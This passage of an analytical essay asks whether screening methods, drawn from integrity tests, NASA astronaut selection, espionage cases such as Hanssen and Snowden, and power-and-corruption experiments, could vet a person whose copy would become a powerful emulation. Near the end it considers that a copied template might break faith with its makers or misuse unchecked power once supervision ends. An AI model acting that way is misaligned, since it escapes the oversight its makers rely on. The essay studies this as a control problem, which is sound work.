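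Research on psychopathy, which includes traits close to the opposite of honesty-humility, has a similar problem. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people in total. According to PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, people with stronger psychopathic traits showed more counterproductive behaviour, but most of the effect came from "secondary" traits, the impulsive and badly controlled side of psychopathy rather than the callous and manipulative side. A callous manipulator with good self-control might therefore be hard to detect in data of this kind.

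### Petty theft and grave betrayal

Researchers study lateness, pilfering and false sick days because these are common and recorded. It is hard to know how far the results apply to more serious misconduct. Sackett uses a short quiz to show how much honesty depends on the situation. He lists several ways to get an extra $20, such as taking it from a friend's wallet or a cash drawer, or keeping it when a shop assistant gives too much change. Many people who would keep the change would never take money from a friend's wallet.

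A test that asks about petty offences can also fail the wrong people. *Toward a Typology of Counterproductive Employees* sorted workers by the kinds of misconduct they reported. One group, the "reserved opportunists", admitted to some time-wasting and poor attendance, though less than average, and to very little serious misconduct. An employer who screens for petty offences might reject them yet accept a patient spy, who would take care never to pilfer.

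The link between small and large offences could be quite weak. Suppose a test predicts petty misconduct with a validity of 0.3, and petty misconduct has a correlation of 0.1 with grave betrayal. If the test has no other connection with betrayal, its validity for predicting betrayal is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. Nobody knows the real correlation between petty misconduct and grave betrayal, because grave betrayals are too rare to measure it and the people who commit them try to avoid detection.

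The Defense Department's personnel security research centre commissioned the 1992 analysis by Ones and colleagues. About three-quarters of the coefficients they collected came from service industries, especially shops.

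## What can astronaut selection tell about an exceptional person?

Most research on integrity tests comes from employers that have many ordinary jobs to fill and cannot turn most applicants away. NASA has thousands of applicants for a few places, so it can reject anyone it has doubts about. A panel choosing a template could do the same.

### From thousands of applicants to ten

In 2009, 3,535 people applied to become astronauts. As *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009* describes, NASA invited 123 of them to Houston for a first interview, a medical review and psychological tests. It called 48 back for a second interview and more medical and behavioural assessment, then chose nine, or about one applicant in 390.

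The odds have since lengthened. *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection* (Beven, Holland and colleagues, 2018) counts 18,357 applicants for the class of 2017 and partly credits the rise to the film *The Martian*. Of these applicants, 11,886 met the basic requirements and 439 were highly qualified. NASA saw 120 semi-finalists and 50 finalists, and chose 12. For the most recent class, it picked ten people from more than 8,000 (NASA, 2025). Applications for the next class closed on 3 December 2026 (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Seeks Next Generation of Explorers to Join Astronaut Corps*).

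These ratios make psychological testing look more powerful than it is. In 2017, NASA cut 18,357 applicants to 120 before anyone took a psychological test. It could do so because achievements are documented. collectSPACE's *NASA is recruiting new astronauts who could help build a moon base* (2026) lists the current requirements, which include an advanced degree in a technical subject or test pilot training, plus three years of professional experience or up to 1,500 hours of flying. A panel choosing a template could check a candidate's achievements just as easily, but it would have no comparable record of their integrity.

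### Ruling out illness

NASA's psychologists and psychiatrists make two separate assessments. The psychiatric assessment is used to select people out. An examiner decides whether a finalist has a mental disorder that the medical standards exclude, and advises a medical board. Beven and colleagues put the historical disqualification rate at 2%.

In *Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications* (1992), Faulk, Santy and colleagues tested a structured version of the interview on 106 applicants who had passed the initial screening. Nine met the criteria for a diagnosis, and two of the disorders were disqualifying. In an earlier round, Santy, Faulk and Holland found diagnosable conditions in nine of 117 applicants.

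People who badly want to fly in space have good reason to hide their symptoms. Faulk and colleagues therefore also counted "near" diagnoses, where an applicant met at least half of the criteria, as evidence that interviewers could overcome this reluctance. The count suggests that some applicants were frank, but it can't show how many others hid everything.

### Finding good crewmates

The suitability assessment "selects in," meaning it looks for strengths that suit an applicant to the job. To prepare for the 2017 round, NASA staff studied future missions with veteran space station astronauts and settled on six competencies: self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, living in a small group, solving operational problems, and knowing how to lead and follow. Honesty is not on the list, although it may be among the more detailed sub-competencies, which NASA keeps secret.

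The 120 semi-finalists took about six hours of personality, reasoning and judgment tests. The 50 finalists came to Houston in groups of ten, one group a week. Each did timed tasks alone and two team exercises, one of them designed to be mentally exhausting, while psychologists watched. The finalists also rated one another. A psychologist and a psychiatrist then interviewed each finalist for three and a half hours, and NASA staff moved between rooms to keep the interviewers' standards consistent. All the examiners discussed each case and agreed on a suitability rating, which the selection board did not have to follow.

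This assessment is much richer than a questionnaire. Structured interviews are among the better predictors of job performance, and it is probably harder to fake patience with a tired teammate than to claim it on a form. But finalists know that psychologists are watching, and they only have to behave well for a week, while a stay on the space station often lasts six months.

For a long time NASA made little use of psychological assessment in choosing astronauts. Two psychologists and two psychiatrists sat on the committee that chose the first seven in 1959. By 1987, however, the psychiatric evaluation had shrunk from 30 hours, including tests under stress, to a two-hour interview whose content was up to the examiner, according to a 1991 article excerpted in *This Month in Aerospace Medicine History* (2016). *Astronaut Selection and Potential Risk Management* (Kim, 2024) dates a standard version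 of the evaluation to 1989. *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* (Holland, 2000) acknowledges that for many years psychological selection meant only screening for mental illness.

NASA's *Report to the Administrator* (2007) found that selectors still used the suitability results "rarely and inconsistently". Psychologists joined the board's interviews and final deliberations for the class of 2009, fifty years after the first selection. NASA could afford any assessment it wanted, but early missions were short, and a difficult colleague matters less on a flight of a few days.

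Selectors may also favor traits that have little to do with the job. Kim reports that applicants with odd habits or contentious political opinions have been less likely to become astronauts. That preference may reduce conflict on a space station, but a panel choosing a template could end up rewarding people for never having said anything controversial.

### Personality and performance

Researchers studying whether personality predicts astronauts' performance have mostly measured performance by asking other astronauts. In *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria*, Rose, Helmreich and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 66 serving astronauts and 103 candidates, and collected ratings of 84 astronauts from their colleagues and supervisors. People who combined a strong drive to achieve with good interpersonal skills were the most likely to be among their colleagues'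 top five and the least likely to be among the bottom five.

*Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1994), a fuller analysis of 65 astronauts, found that five parts of the questionnaires were related to effectiveness. Effective astronauts tended to be agreeable, patient and not egotistical, but also less open to new ideas and more "subordinate and gullible". The relationships were nonlinear. Astronauts with very little of an undesirable trait, such as impatience, were all among the most effective, but those with a lot of it were found at every level of effectiveness, so high impatience was only a weak sign of low effectiveness.

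McFadden, Helmreich and colleagues reported in the same year that astronauts with the "right stuff", meaning high drive and warmth towards others, got better ratings for social compatibility and overall performance. The same four researchers wrote both papers and probably used much the same data, so the two findings are not independent.

Colleagues' ratings are also an imperfect criterion, since people may overrate a colleague they like. NASA's managers seem to have given likeability little weight. In *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (1993), Rose and colleagues found that flight assignments were related to seniority and colleagues' ratings of competence, but not to supervisors' ratings or colleagues' views on who was good to live with.

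If these findings are right, they describe an excellent astronaut. A crew member who defers to mission control and doesn't question the plan may be a great asset. But an emulation would have no mission control above it, and a gullible one could be a disaster. A panel therefore couldn't use a profile of exceptional people in one job to select for another, even if the profile were accurate.

Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004), in *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, analysed questionnaires from 259 NASA finalists between 1989 and 1995. They found no difference in personality between the 63 whom NASA chose and the 196 it rejected.

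*Psychometric Personality Differences Between Candidates in Astronaut Selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016), a German Aerospace Center study, covers the 902 people who took aptitude tests for the European Space Agency in 2008 and 2009. Of these, 710 failed the tests, 146 failed the exercises and interviews that followed, and 46 received a recommendation. Those who failed the aptitude tests were more anxious and irritable on average than those who passed, possibly because nerves hurt their performance. Among the 192 who passed, the panel's final rating correlated at 0.19 with drive to achieve and 0.18 with physical vitality.

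Those correlations are weak and may partly be luck. The researchers examined 46 personality scales and found three significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about two at the usual threshold. The panel also considered all the collected data, so its rating was not fully independent of the questionnaires. More importantly, the rating was the selectors' opinion of a candidate, and nobody compared it with how the person later performed in space.

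### Why the records teach so little

NASA cannot observe how the people it rejects would have performed, so range restriction is extreme. Suppose an agency gives ten applicants a teamwork test, and that we somehow know how each of them would perform in space:

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in space | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

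Across all ten, the correlation between score and performance is 0.90, far better than any real test achieves. If the agency hires only the four applicants who scored 7 or more, their performance is 8, 10, 7 and 9, and the correlation among them is zero. An agency that looked only at its own astronauts would decide that the test was worthless, although it had kept out the six worst performers. A test that really was worthless could give the same result, and the agency could not tell the two apart.

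A more realistic test would do little better. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants and the agency takes the top 1%, the correlation among those it hires would be about 0.18, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed. Researchers would need about 250 astronauts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. NASA has chosen only 370 people since 1959, and collectSPACE counts 32 active astronauts today. NASA doesn't choose people on a single score, so the range of scores on any one test is probably less restricted than this example assumes. But self-selection also narrows the range, since few very anxious people apply.

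Small samples would be a problem even without range restriction. If researchers found a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and performance among 65 astronauts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. For a single class of 12, the range would be −0.33 to 0.75, so the test might predict performance very well or favor the weaker candidates.

It also takes years to learn whether a selection method worked. *NASA's Astronaut Corps* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2010) reports that the agency could not yet judge whether psychological testing had improved its choice of the nine candidates in 2009, because up to eight years can pass between hiring someone and their return from a first long mission. By then, the agency may have changed its tests.

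Privacy limits what outsiders can learn from the existing data. The inspector general's staff confirmed that NASA had put the selection scores of 53 astronauts into a database and computed correlations with performance ratings, but their report does not give the results. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that an analysis of Europe's few astronauts might reveal who they were. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, a study of 12 space station astronauts, does not disclose which agencies its subjects worked for.

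Psychologists often check their tests against expert opinion. Galarza (1999) describes personality and biographical measures that were related to expert and interview ratings of the skills needed on the space station. This is some evidence that the tests measure what experts look for, but the experts could be wrong.

### Lisa Nowak

On 5 February 2007, police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Lisa Nowak, a Navy officer and astronaut who had flown on the space shuttle the previous year. They charged her with attempted kidnapping, battery, attempted vehicle burglary with battery, and destroying evidence. She later pleaded guilty to lesser charges.

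The Johnson Space Center, where Nowak worked, looked for warning signs it had missed. *JSC Internal Assessment of Medical Practices after Nowak Incident* (NASA, 2007) reports nothing worrying in her medical and psychological records or in the accounts of her crew's doctors. Colleagues described her as private, organised and very capable, though sometimes demanding. She had trained hard and performed well in orbit. A few people recalled that she had been rude to staff at an event in New York, or disappointed when another astronaut got a place on a later flight. The centre concluded that nothing could have predicted what happened.

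That conclusion suited the centre, since the alternative was that its own staff had missed something, but it is probably fair about her selection. Many people are rude at an event or disappointed at work, and very few are later charged with attempted kidnapping. NASA had chosen Nowak to do well on a mission, and she did. Her arrest concerned her private life, which the selection process was not designed to predict.

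A committee of outside doctors and a lawyer, whose findings are in the *Report to the Administrator*, agreed that neither screening nor regular evaluation could predict an "act of passion", but thought that both could identify people at higher risk so they could get help early. NASA had few ways of doing this. Once selected, an astronaut had no further psychological evaluation unless assigned to a long mission. The chief of the Astronaut Office was supposed to write more than 100 appraisals a year, and years often went by without one. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of any astronaut who had ever sought mental health care for themselves. Astronauts and staff feared that colleagues would shun them for reporting a problem, whether their own or someone else's.

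Crews on nuclear weapons bases have similar reasons to keep quiet, but their commanders must keep observing them. NASA had its own personnel reliability programme, but the rules specifically excluded astronauts. The committee wanted astronauts to join a formal programme of this kind. Instead, NASA suspended its programme in 2009, introduced a yearly psychological evaluation for all astronauts, and told them to report any treatment they received elsewhere. The inspector general confirmed that the new rules existed but did not test whether they worked.

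## Why did people who passed screening still betray their trust?

In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the National Research Council observed that the people accused or convicted in a number of major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. A vetted person can fail in four ways. They may have hidden a fault all along. Someone may have known about the fault and done nothing. They may have changed after they got the post. Or they may have broken the trust because they thought it was right. Better initial screening would mainly help to find hidden faults.

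### What the FBI missed in Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked for much of his career on catching Soviet spies. In November 1979 he began spying for the Soviets himself. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) that he continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. The office also reported that he had betrayed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom lost their lives.

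The vetters who cleared Hanssen in 1976 apparently knew of nothing against him, and their successors barely checked him. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test in 25 years. He used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with his Russian handlers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blind Mole Hunters* (2003). In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that he suspected Hanssen of spying, but nothing came of it. The inspector general concluded that the FBI's poor oversight and almost blind trust in its own agents did more to keep him hidden than any great skill at spying (Anderson, 2003, *Probe faults FBI for failing to catch spy Robert Hanssen*).

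Hanssen hid his crimes for two decades, but he may have had nothing to hide when he was hired in 1976. His first known offence came three years later. If he had a fault when he was hired, it was a willingness to betray his country that he had not yet acted on and may not have known about.

Ana Montes is a clearer example of a fault that was there at the start. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a fellow student recruited her to work for Cuba. In March 1985 the two women secretly travelled there for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes spied for 17 years and rose to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba.

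### What the army could have known about Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

If Ivins was guilty, his case shows a known problem that nobody acted on. A panel that later examined his psychiatric records concluded that he was already seriously disturbed when the army hired him in 1980, and that the records would have disqualified him from working with anthrax. He had given officials permission to see them, but nobody followed up. In 2000, more than a year before the letters, he emailed a former colleague that he was having paranoid thoughts. The psychiatrist Ronald Schouten (2019) recounts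 in *NC3 Insider Threats* that Ivins did eventually lose access to the anthrax laboratory, but the reason was that he had broken safety rules.

Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defence contractor, had passed repeated background investigations before he shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. There was a warning less than a month earlier: Herbig reports that Alexis spoke to medical and security staff about his mental health.

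In both cases, an official could have taken the man off sensitive work while someone found out more, as commanders on nuclear bases often do. The need to act is easier to see afterwards, because many people tell a doctor or a friend about frightening thoughts and never hurt anyone.

### Andreas Lubitz after his last medical

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out.

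The authorities knew that Lubitz had suffered from depression, which had interrupted his pilot training in 2008. Once doctors judged that he had recovered, he received a medical certificate that would become invalid if he relapsed. He passed a medical examination every year, the last in July 2014.

Lubitz's symptoms returned that December. He saw several doctors over the next three months, and two weeks before the crash one of them suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. Some signed him off work, but none told the airline or the aviation authority, partly because German law strictly protects medical confidentiality. Lubitz, who stood to lose his career, hid the sick notes.

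The doctor who passed Lubitz as fit to fly in July 2014 may have been right. Lubitz's history suggested that he might become ill again, but nobody could know then whether or when he would.

Other people change for more ordinary reasons. Harold Nicholson became a CIA officer in the 1980s and started selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He blamed a bitter and costly divorce. Herbig notes that he did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances. The polygraph worked in this case, but only 16 months after he had started selling secrets.

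### Edward Snowden's reasons

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked classified documents about American surveillance programmes, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013. He said he did it because the public had a right to know that its government was collecting records of its communications in bulk.

Snowden had worked for the CIA and had held a Top Secret clearance for years. A private company carried out his last reinvestigation in 2011, and a government inspector general later told Congress that there might have been problems with it. But it is hard to say what a perfect investigation would have found. In an online chat in 2009, Snowden had written that people who leaked secrets should be shot. If an interviewer had asked him that year about leaking, he could have condemned it sincerely and passed a lie detector test. By early 2013 he had changed his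 mind so completely that, by his own account, he took his final job to gather evidence.

People still disagree about whether Edward Snowden betrayed a trust or kept a more important one. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records that he exposed. His critics reply that many of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that disclosing them helped hostile governments.

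The choice is fairly simple for a security agency, because it needs people who will keep its secrets whatever they think of those secrets. A panel choosing a template would have a harder choice. It would presumably want someone whose conscience would make them refuse to take part in an atrocity, but the same conscience might lead a copy of that person to break a promise to the people who made the copy.

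### Two hundred and nine spies

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. The best data come from the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, which started its espionage database after a Navy radioman, John Walker, was found to have spied for nearly 20 years. Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015, some of whom defected or died before they could be convicted.

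When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Many of those without a clearance worked with someone who had access to secrets. At least 12 had once had access themselves, and either remembered what they had seen or had kept documents. So roughly 150 of the 209 had been trusted with secrets at some point.

Researchers also judged each person's main motive:

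| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Wanting to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Money was the main motive for about half of them. Divided loyalties, meaning putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, have become almost as common a motive as money among people who began spying since 1990. Many of those with divided loyalties probably thought they were doing right. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years and took no payment. Coercion has not been anyone's main motive since the 1970s, although security officials still worry a lot about blackmail.

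These judgments are rough because the researchers worked mainly from press reports, books and court papers, and because caught spies tend to explain themselves in flattering ways.

The most important question for screening is how many of these people already meant to spy when they were hired. By one count, Montes was the only one. That count is probably too low, because Herbig's own case histories include two more. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, the student who in turn recruited Montes, six years before Velazquez's first government job. Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers to look for work with access to secrets, and he then moved from part-time teaching at the State Department to a permanent post with a clearance.

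Even if ten people had joined an agency in order to spy, they would be only 5% of the total. Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, 34 were at least 40 years old when they started, and few of those can have been new to working life. Most spies therefore seem to have decided to spy well after their first vetting. But people who join an agency in order to spy may be the hardest to catch. Montes, Velazquez and Myers all had professional training and went undetected for many years, and others like them may still be spying.

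### The missing comparison group

Everyone in the database was caught or at least came to light. Fifty-four of the 209 people never passed on any information, often because the buyer was an undercover FBI agent. Spies careful enough to avoid detection are not included, so the data probably make spies look more careless than they are.

The study also has no comparison group. Herbig reports that 68 of the spies, or 33%, were having trouble with debt in the months before they started spying. That is a warning sign only if such trouble is less common among loyal people. If 10% of all clearance holders have it, debtors are more than four times as likely to spy as other people, but if 33% do, they are no more likely to. More than 20 million Americans have held clearances since the Second World War, but nobody has examined the lives of the loyal ones the way reporters and prosecutors examine a spy's.

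Once someone is arrested for espionage, journalists look for debts, affairs and grudges, and usually find some. Of the 209 spies, 20 had marital problems and 19 separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying. If reporters investigated 209 randomly chosen engineers as thoroughly, they might find nearly as many such problems.

Herbig reports a decline in long-term spying, which she finds encouraging. Among people who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or longer, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began later. Better detection may be part of the reason. But someone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in the data, so the most recent figure is bound to be too low. Velazquez's case, for example, became public only in 2013, some 30 years after Cuba recruited her.

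### The critical path

The psychologist Eric Shaw and others have tried to explain how a person with no plan to betray anyone ends up doing so. They describe a "critical path" in which personal traits, stress and the employer's response combine.

Suppose that Ruth, the radar engineer, has always borne grudges. This personal trait causes no trouble for years. Then her mother dies and her employer passes her over for promotion in the same month. She begins to quarrel with colleagues and to copy files she does not need. Her manager gives her a written warning and moves her to a duller job without asking what is wrong, and this confirms her belief that the company is against her. A week later a bill arrives that she can't pay, and she remembers a stranger at a conference who offered her consulting work.

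No one step would have been enough, since most people who bear a grudge or lose their mother never commit a serious offence. Herbig describes a 2006 comparison, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, of spies and people who had sabotaged their employers' computers. In both groups, the researchers found predisposing traits, stressful events and worrying behaviour that others could have seen. In many cases, the organisation had ignored or missed rule violations. The researchers also counted punishment by the employer as a stress, so a clumsy response can make matters worse.

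The account fits many cases well, but it may be too broad to distinguish offenders from other people. Its list of stresses includes marriage, promotion and the birth of a child as well as divorce and dismissal, so almost everyone goes through several in a decade. It is also easy to find such a path once a crime is known. A proper test would have to score employees in advance, which is difficult because grave offences are as rare among them as among clearance holders.

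I think the critical path is more useful as advice to managers than as a way to identify future spies. Helping an employee through a divorce is worthwhile even if that employee would never have sold secrets.

### What the biosecurity board concluded in 2009

After the FBI named Ivins, the American government asked an advisory board of scientists and security experts whether laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins should have a national reliability programme like the one for nuclear weapons. Its answer was the NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). (NSABB stands for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.)

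The board first listed the qualities it would want in a laboratory worker, including emotional stability, sound judgment, no felony convictions, no ties to terrorists and no vulnerability to coercion. It then looked for ways to measure these qualities and found that some were extremely hard to measure objectively, that nobody knew whether they predicted betrayal, and that there was no agreed method for turning the results into a decision.

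The board accepted that personality and other psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but judged that identifying a person with malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". It called credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to professors, whose finances naturally differ. It knew of no evidence that medical examinations would protect against insiders.

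The board therefore advised against a compulsory national programme. It expected such a programme to be expensive, to push good researchers into other fields or countries, and possibly to increase the danger by isolating those who stayed. Germs also differ from warheads because most occur in nature and a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample.

The board's preferred alternative was engaged leadership, meaning managers who know their staff, take security seriously and make it normal to report concerns. Its evidence for this sensible advice was that many of the people it consulted recommended it. The board had rejected psychological testing for lack of proof that it worked, but it had no better proof for its own proposal. While the evidence is so weak, it is fair to prefer leadership because it is cheaper and less likely to do harm.

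Two other points weaken the report. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the government's security check, and the board took this as a sign that laboratories were already filtering out unsuitable people. It could equally mean that the check rarely detects them. The board also received no briefing on what the investigation of Ivins had revealed about how his employers judged his reliability, although his case had prompted the review.

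### Watching and helping people after appointment

If most betrayals begin after hiring, employers should put much of their effort into the years that follow, as Schouten concludes. The spread of continuous vetting suggests that the American government agrees. Schouten thinks a federal programme for detecting insiders probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass violence. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI introduced far more polygraph tests, financial disclosure by staff and central monitoring of computer use, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*.

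Monitoring depends heavily on colleagues, who usually see trouble first, but many are unwilling to report it. Herbig cites a 1994 national poll that asked what people should do if they saw a colleague breaking security rules. About half would report it at once, and the other half would first try to persuade the colleague to stop. In later discussion groups, people with clearances said they would report something clearly linked to security, such as classified papers kept at home, but were more reluctant to report drinking or a failing marriage. This reluctance is decent and often right, since slurred speech, for example, may be a sign of low blood sugar rather than drink. But on the critical path account, drinking and marital trouble come early, while there is still time to help, and by the time a colleague has secret papers at home it may be too late.

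The main drawback of monitoring is that it can discourage people from seeking help. Lubitz hid his illness because he expected to lose his licence, and NASA's astronauts avoided psychiatrists for similar reasons. A stricter system might have caught Lubitz sooner, or might have kept him from seeing any doctor. European regulators tried to allow for both possibilities. They now require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers, and to give them access to a confidential support programme, often run by other pilots.

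The biosecurity board similarly hoped that laboratory staff would see reporting a colleague as a way to get them help. It expected most worrying behaviour to be temporary and to result from bereavement, divorce or other private trouble. Its later advice, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, left each laboratory to weigh the risks and then consider video monitoring and a two-person rule.

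Nobody has shown by experiment that any of these measures prevents grave betrayals, for the same reasons that nobody can count the betrayals the nuclear programmes have prevented. The case for support rests on when known betrayals happened, how often someone had noticed a problem, and the fact that support does some good anyway. The case for intrusive surveillance is weaker because surveillance burdens everyone and its benefits are just as hard to measure.

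### A person copied on one day

Engineers would copy a template at a single moment, so vetting could at best establish what that person was like on the day of the scan. Any hidden fault would pass into the copy. If engineers had scanned Lubitz on the day of his medical in July 2014, the copy would have been in good health with a tendency to severe depression. If they had scanned Snowden in early 2009, the copy would have despised leakers.

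The copy would then start to change, probably under more strain than any employee has faced. Bereavement, separation from a partner, moving away and starting a new job all appear on lists of stresses that can lead to betrayal. An emulation might go through all four on the day it was switched on. Hanssen began spying three years after the FBI hired him, a span that a fast-running emulation could live through in less than a year.

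## Does good conduct under supervision predict good conduct with unchecked power?

Missile officers, clearance holders, cashiers and astronauts all have colleagues who may report them, rules with penalties for breaking them, and a superior who can remove them from their post. Even the president, whom no programme screens, can lose an election. An emulation powerful enough to reshape the world might face none of these limits, so a panel would have to use a candidate's record under such limits to predict how the candidate would behave without them.

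### The missing step

Such a panel would have to reason as follows. The candidate behaved well for many years while other people could catch and remove her. Whatever made her behave well will still influence her when nobody can catch or remove her. So she will use unchecked power well.

A candidate's record shows only that she behaved well under supervision. Predicting that she will behave well with unchecked power requires assuming that her good conduct will continue. That assumption could be false if incentives produced her good conduct, if power changes her, or if her new role involves decisions that following rules can't guide.

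A simple model helps to separate these possibilities. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, describe a leader who can take money from a group. Let *l* be what she gains from each extra unit she takes, *n* the most that people think it fair for her to take, and *c* the discomfort she feels for each unit beyond that. She takes more than *n* only if *l* is greater than *c*. The model has no term for punishment, because leaders in the experiments faced none. If *s* is the penalty she can expect for each unit, she behaves well under supervision when:

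*c* + *s* > *l*

A clean record shows that conscience and fear of the penalty together outweighed the gain, but not how much each contributed. Suppose the gain from stealing is 1 and the expected penalty is 5. Anna's conscience counts for 3 and Ben's for 0.2, so neither steals. If the penalty disappears, only Ben steals. Bendahan and colleagues assume that *c* falls as power grows. If that reduced Anna's conscience from 3 to 0.75, she would steal too. Where people disagree about what is fair, there is no agreed *n*, so the model cannot be used to determine what good conduct would be.

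A clean record does little to distinguish Anna from Ben. Suppose half the candidates are like Anna and half like Ben, and that 95% of the Annas and 90% of the Bens finish a 20-year career with a clean record. By Bayes' rule, 51% of the candidates with clean records will be Annas. Seeing how candidates act when they could steal with no risk of discovery would be far more informative. If 90% of the Annas and 30% of the Bens resisted, 75% of the candidates who resisted would be Annas. But there is usually no record of what people do when nobody is watching, so researchers create such situations in laboratories.

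### Dividing money with no penalties

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader chose how to divide money with one or three followers, who sat in the same room but did not know which leader was theirs. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to make everyone equal, or take 50 extra points, which cost her followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost their followers 180 in total.

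The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to take extra money in each condition:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with more followers or more options were greedier, and those with both were the greediest. The researchers conclude that power corrupts. But the fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, and some people may have been willing to act greedily for the larger sum but not the smaller one. Adding followers left the gain unchanged but spread the loss, so that each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. The researchers acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. In both cases, a leader could have behaved worse without any change in her character.

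The stakes were small. Fifty points were worth $2.80 and 150 points $8.40, and leaders took home an average of $15.60. These are fair sums for 15 minutes of a student's time, but how someone behaves with them is little evidence of what they would do with the world's resources. A person who takes a few dollars from strangers in a game might be horrified at the idea of seriously harming them, and someone who easily resists a few dollars may never have faced a temptation that matters to her.

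### Whether honesty protected the leaders

The second experiment is more useful for vetting because the researchers measured the students' honesty seven weeks before the game. They used the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures honesty-humility, among other traits. Honesty-humility predicts self-reported misconduct at work. Just before the game, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default division, 16% the equal one and 3% the greedy one. The researchers told the students these results, so every leader knew what the group thought was right.

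The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. In the first stage, each had one follower and could take an extra 50 points, now worth $1. For 96 of them, nothing changed after that. The other 72 received two more followers in the second stage, and in the third they could take an extra 150 points, or $3, at each decision.

Most leaders had said that a responsible leader would not take the greedy option. In the last ten decisions, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took it, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

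Students who were more honest made fewer greedy choices at first. But honesty did not noticeably slow the increase in greed as power grew, and Bendahan and colleagues conclude that it did not protect leaders from corruption.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Across all the leaders, honesty still had a correlation of −0.22 with greedy choices in the last stage, compared with −0.30 in the first, so honest people still behaved somewhat better than others. Only 72 leaders gained power, too few to measure the protective effect of honesty precisely. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that high honesty might have cancelled more than half of the effect of power, or might have made it worse. The safest reading is that the experiment found no sign of protection but could have missed a moderate amount.

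Observed behaviour predicted greed at least as well as the questionnaire did. Before the game, each student had decided whether to share a sum of money with an anonymous partner who had trusted them with it. Selfishness in that decision correlated at 0.33 with greed in the last stage of the game, and greed in the first stage correlated at 0.79 with greed in the last. The second correlation is inflated because more than half of the leaders faced the same choices throughout. Still, it suggests that what people do with a little unchecked power is a fairly good guide to what they will do with slightly more. Nobody supervised these leaders at any stage, so the result is not evidence about people who have only ever worked under supervision.

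The effect of power was also more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. This is one result from a small group of students with an average age of 21, so it is a poor basis for selecting candidates.

### Whether power changes people or brings out what is there

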